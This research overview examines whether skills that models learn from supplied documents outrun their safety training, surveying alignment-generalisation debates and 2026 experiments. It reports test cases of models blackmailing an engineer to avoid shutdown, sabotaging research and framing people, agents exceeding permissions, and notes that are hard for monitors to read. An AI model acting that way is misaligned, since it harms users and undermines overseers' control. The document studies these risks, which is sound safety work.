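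The same method would work for ARC-AGI-3, since 25 of its games are public and a program can check whether a player has won. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to show whether it used this method. Even if it did, Astra could not have memorised the hidden games and had to discover their rules as it played. Its notes from one game show this process, with the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" written in a shorthand it had made up for mechanisms of different colours. It also finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them.

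Practice on similar games can make a model better at learning during the test, so the two explanations are compatible. When researchers trained Qwen3-14B on five other games, it also got better at learning Maze from its own attempts. Practice on thousands of puzzle games may teach a model which experiments to try first and which kinds of rules are likely. That would be a real ability to learn new games, but perhaps only games of a familiar type. The published scores can't show how much of Astra's improvement comes from such practice and how much from better general reasoning.

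Testing the same models on games with different controls and kinds of rules would help separate the two possible causes. If Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shrank sharply, practice on similar games would be the more likely cause. ARC Prize cautions that its games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

Astra also approached the games in a similar way to how the strongest models approached Brainfuck. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards and patrols, then programs for combat and predicting the patrols' movements. The game was new, but searching a maze and simulating movement are standard programming tasks.

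In both cases, the model could also find out when it was wrong. A failed program produces an error message, and a mistaken idea about a game leads to an unexpected move on the grid. The Kalamang prompt provides no feedback on a bad translation, so a model that misreads a rule will misread it again in the next sentence. A field linguist would test sentences on a speaker and correct the analysis, but the grammar-book experiments never let a model do this.

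## What follows for safety testing and training done before release?

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities and trains it to behave acceptably, for example to be honest and to stay within its permissions. At that point the model hasn't read the documents that users will later put in its prompt. This leads to an argument for concern, with three premises:

1. A model can gain a usable skill from text that someone supplies after release.
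2. The model lacked that skill when the developer tested it and gave it safety training.
3. The effects of safety training need not extend to the model's uses of the new skill.

If all three are true, a model can gain capabilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Suppose a developer has trained a model to ask before it deletes a user's files. A company then gives the model the manual for a new database language, in which the command "fold" erases a table. The model may learn to write working programs from the manual, but it might not ask before it uses "fold". The developer couldn't have checked this case before the manual existed. The argument shows only that such failures are possible, and most of the disagreement is about how likely they are.

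### What the language experiments support

The experiments support the claim that a model can gain a usable skill from supplied text, within limits. In the clearest case, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved very few problems in the programming language Cangjie unaided, but solved most of them when it could search the documentation and run its code. The translation results are weaker evidence, because native speakers of Kanuri rarely preferred GPT-4.1's translations to human ones. Small models also often failed to combine rules in ways they hadn't practised.

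Most of these gains probably came from recombination, in which the model applies operations it had already learned to new facts. That is enough for the argument, because such a combination can make a dangerous task possible. But recombination also gives some reason to expect safety training to carry over. A model that applies its usual programming methods to a new language may also ask permission as it usually does.

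The skill was only partly missing before release. Models could hardly translate Kalamang without the book, so a tester who simply asked for a translation would have found almost no skill. But reading a book doesn't change a model's weights, so a tester who supplied the same book would have got much the same translations as a later user. The models could also already use reference material in general, and training seems to have produced much of that ability. They lacked only the text, though testers can't supply a manual that hasn't been written yet.

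The experiments provide no evidence about whether safety training extends to new skills. Translating "the dog ate the fish" doesn't require a model to choose between completing a task and respecting someone's wishes, so even a perfect score wouldn't be evidence of how the model behaves when those conflict.

### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

The worry about safety training is a narrower form of the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Capabilities are what a system can do, and alignment is how well its aims match what people want. Either one generalises if it carries over to situations unlike those in training.

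Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave an early statement of the claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that produces good behaviour in every training case and would produce bad behaviour elsewhere. He also thinks that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that training can find, while alignment has no such core.

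In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects some AI system to become skilled enough in fields such as physics and bioengineering to threaten the world, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will fail at the same time. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so they all push a system towards general competence, but nothing pushes its goals towards its developers' goals as strongly.

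Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire because these helped them do so. When people became able to understand genetics, they invented condoms rather than starting to value the spread of their genes for its own sake. Soares counts a model's good answers to moral questions as little evidence against his view. He concedes the awkward result that people who doubt him now may get no convincing warning before it is too late.

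*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at Goodfire AI, illustrates the difference with two flaws that training might leave in a model. In the first, the model has learned a false rule that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. When it relies on the rule, its results conflict with other facts or its code fails, so it can find and correct the mistake. In the second, training meant to teach niceness has also taught the model to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but no failed calculation shows that the desire is wrong, so whether the model tries to change depends on what it already wants.

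The experiments with rare programming languages fit the part of this argument about capability, since GPT-5.4 did far better once it could run its programs and correct the errors. But a model can't learn from an error message that the user would object to what a working program does.

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), replies that evolution is a poor comparison for AI development. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Pope argues that human ability grew suddenly because culture removed this bottleneck, and he sees no bottleneck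 of that size in AI development.

Pope also rejects the idea that humans were trained in one environment and then moved to another, since each person learns from birth in the world they live in. He expects current alignment methods to carry over to more capable models with ordinary engineering work. He worries more about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, which could gradually lead them away from human values.

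In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that understanding the cause of one historical event doesn't make the event useless as evidence. This is a fair point against Pope's strongest wording, but one case with a very different mechanism is weak evidence about a model that reads a manual.

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are often small additions to a much larger network. It is also usually safe for a system to assume an outcome is bad when it is unsure, but uncertainty about how to achieve an outcome is harder to handle.

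If Millidge is right, a model could judge the uses of a skill before it has the skill. In the database example, a model that knows people dislike losing data could see the danger of "fold" as soon as it understood the command. This is a good reason to expect models to know what people want, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on that knowledge, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt they will do.

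Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about how independently an AI system learns. Byrnes worries about systems that produce ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them, because they will discover options their designers never considered. He thought the models of early 2025 could accumulate new knowledge only in training or within a context, and that learning within a context was far more limited than learning through changes to the weights.

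By this standard, a model with a grammar book is a mild case, because the book adds a limited set of facts and doesn't change the weights that hold the model's trained dispositions. A model that learns from its own attempts is closer to what Byrnes describes. GPT-6 Astra learned this way when it worked out the unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3.

### Evidence on whether safety training carries over

Trained dispositions may apply to new skills as readily as to old ones. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether these dispositions carry over to new situations, and the results were mixed.

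According to Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) in *Teaching Claude Why*, nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations. This had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but not for models that could act through tools. In fictional tests, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible.

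They then tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
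| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It did so even though the advice conversations involved no tools and the user faced the dilemma. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader check of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Listing tools in the training conversations also reduced misbehaviour substantially, even though the model didn't need to use them.

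Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found similar transfer at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model did better than one trained on the usual data on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.

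Another experiment at OpenAI, published in March 2026 as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found almost no transfer. It built on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reported that synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems can make a model better aligned. The OpenAI researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 such documents, a second copy on documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

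The documents made a clear difference on multiple-choice questions that resembled them. In most of the conversation tests, the copies trained on good examples and on bad examples scored about the same. On tasks that required the model to act, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. But in Anthropic's experiments, a large set of documents about Claude's principles, with stories of admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models, documents and later training all differed, so we can't tell why the results conflict.

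*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) is closer to the question because it measures capability and safety together. In its tasks, an AI agent can sometimes gain by taking actions it isn't permitted to take. Training on the task alone made the agent do more authorised work in a new setting, but also commit more profitable violations. Safety training reduced violations in the new setting and preserved much of the useful work. It also carried over to 24 new tasks with different wordings and permission limits. When the limits were wider, the agent used the extra freedom. But the new setting changed the names, documents and tool expressions while keeping the underlying rules, so the agent needed little new skill.

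None of these experiments teaches a model a new skill through a document and then tests how it uses that skill. A researcher could do this with an invented database language. The model would first complete tasks in a familiar language, where it reliably asks before deleting data, and then repeat them in the invented language using a manual. The manual would explain what each command does but give no advice about permission. If the model asked less often in the new language, even on tasks where it clearly understood the commands, its safety training would have carried over less well than its programming skill. Checking that it understood the commands would help distinguish disregard for the user from poor skill, such as deleting a table by mistake.

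### Testing with documents before release

One reply to the argument is that developers can test a model's ability to learn from context before release by putting manuals in the prompt and letting it run code. If they also test its conduct under those conditions, they should find many gaps in its safety training early.

Evaluators already accept that a model's measured capabilities depend on how it is tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes evaluations before and after release, and says that better prompting, supporting software and fine-tuning can make capability assessments more reliable. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about what a model can do means little without a description of the test conditions. It cites an observation by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, that models often fail with a bare prompt but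 succeed with tools and other support. It reports that METR, another evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute have identified the same problem.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for tests that measure what a model could do with as much improvement as a motivated bad actor would attempt, such as through fine-tuning, prompting techniques or more computation during use. Giving the model a reference manual would count as a prompting technique. The paper acknowledges that testers can always find some further improvement, so it is unclear when they have done enough.

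The results on rare programming languages and ARC-AGI-3 show that testers would have badly underestimated the models if they had provided only the language documentation or only the standard game software.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. To choose a margin, developers could measure how much a model improves when given harmless material, such as manuals for invented programming languages. They would need many kinds of material, because the ability to learn from context seems to consist of several skills. Byrnes also supports testing before release, but doubts that it can give high confidence about a system that keeps learning new things on its own.

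Good test results for a model alone may also be weak evidence about the product that contains it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that evaluators should also examine how a system behaves in use. Its criteria include whether the system keeps track of information over several turns and follows policies in a realistic workflow. Both matter when a model relies on supplied documents, since it may read a restriction at the start of a task and lose track of it later.

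### Can people monitor or remove what the model learned?

Another reply is that people can read the material a model learns from in context. A company that supplies a manual knows what is in it, and a monitoring program can search the prompt for dangerous material. This is an advantage over training, which spreads what a model learns across billions of weights.

But reading a text doesn't always reveal what a model can do with it. Visser's grammar is hundreds of pages long, and an agent may find its own documents while it works. It may also write notes that are hard to follow, as GPT-6 Astra did when it made up a shorthand for a game. The cartridges that Eyuboglu and colleagues trained are even harder to inspect, because they replace the text with numbers. Anyone monitoring such a system would need to test what it can do as well as read its context.

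The skill also disappears when the context is removed. An operator can delete a manual and start again, which is much easier than removing a skill from the weights. But people who build AI agents often want them to keep what they learn. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises operators to review an agent's successes and failures and add the lessons to its instructions, memory or tools. The weights stay the same, but the agent starts its next task with those lessons available.

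*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that agents also need a slower process that turns stored experience into lasting knowledge. If that process changes the weights, deleting the notes no longer removes the skill, and safety tests of the old weights may not apply to the new ones.

Saved notes don't necessarily give a model a lasting skill. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether a performance gain persists after delay and interference, whether the agent can revise what it learned when conditions change, and whether the gain helps with new tasks. A higher score on one task right after an update doesn't establish any of these.

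Researchers have started to run tests of this kind. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tested agents that made decisions in a simulated market over five learning episodes. It saved a copy of each agent's stored memories or skills before the first episode and after each one, then tried the six copies on episodes the agent hadn't seen. This can show when an agent gained a skill, whether it later lost that skill, and whether it could drop a rule that no longer worked.

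The same copies could also take safety tests. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that an evaluation showing better performance after an update is not evidence of safety unless it also measures safety directly. *DelegateEval* (2026), which concerns agents that provide services to clients on a person's behalf, includes safety conditions in its standard for learning. Testers must keep a copy of the old version, decide in advance what counts as improvement, and compare both versions on independent tasks. They accept a claim of learning only if the new version does better, keeps its earlier abilities and still meets the safety conditions. An operator could do this whenever an agent saves a new manual or set of notes, and restore the old version if the new one fails.
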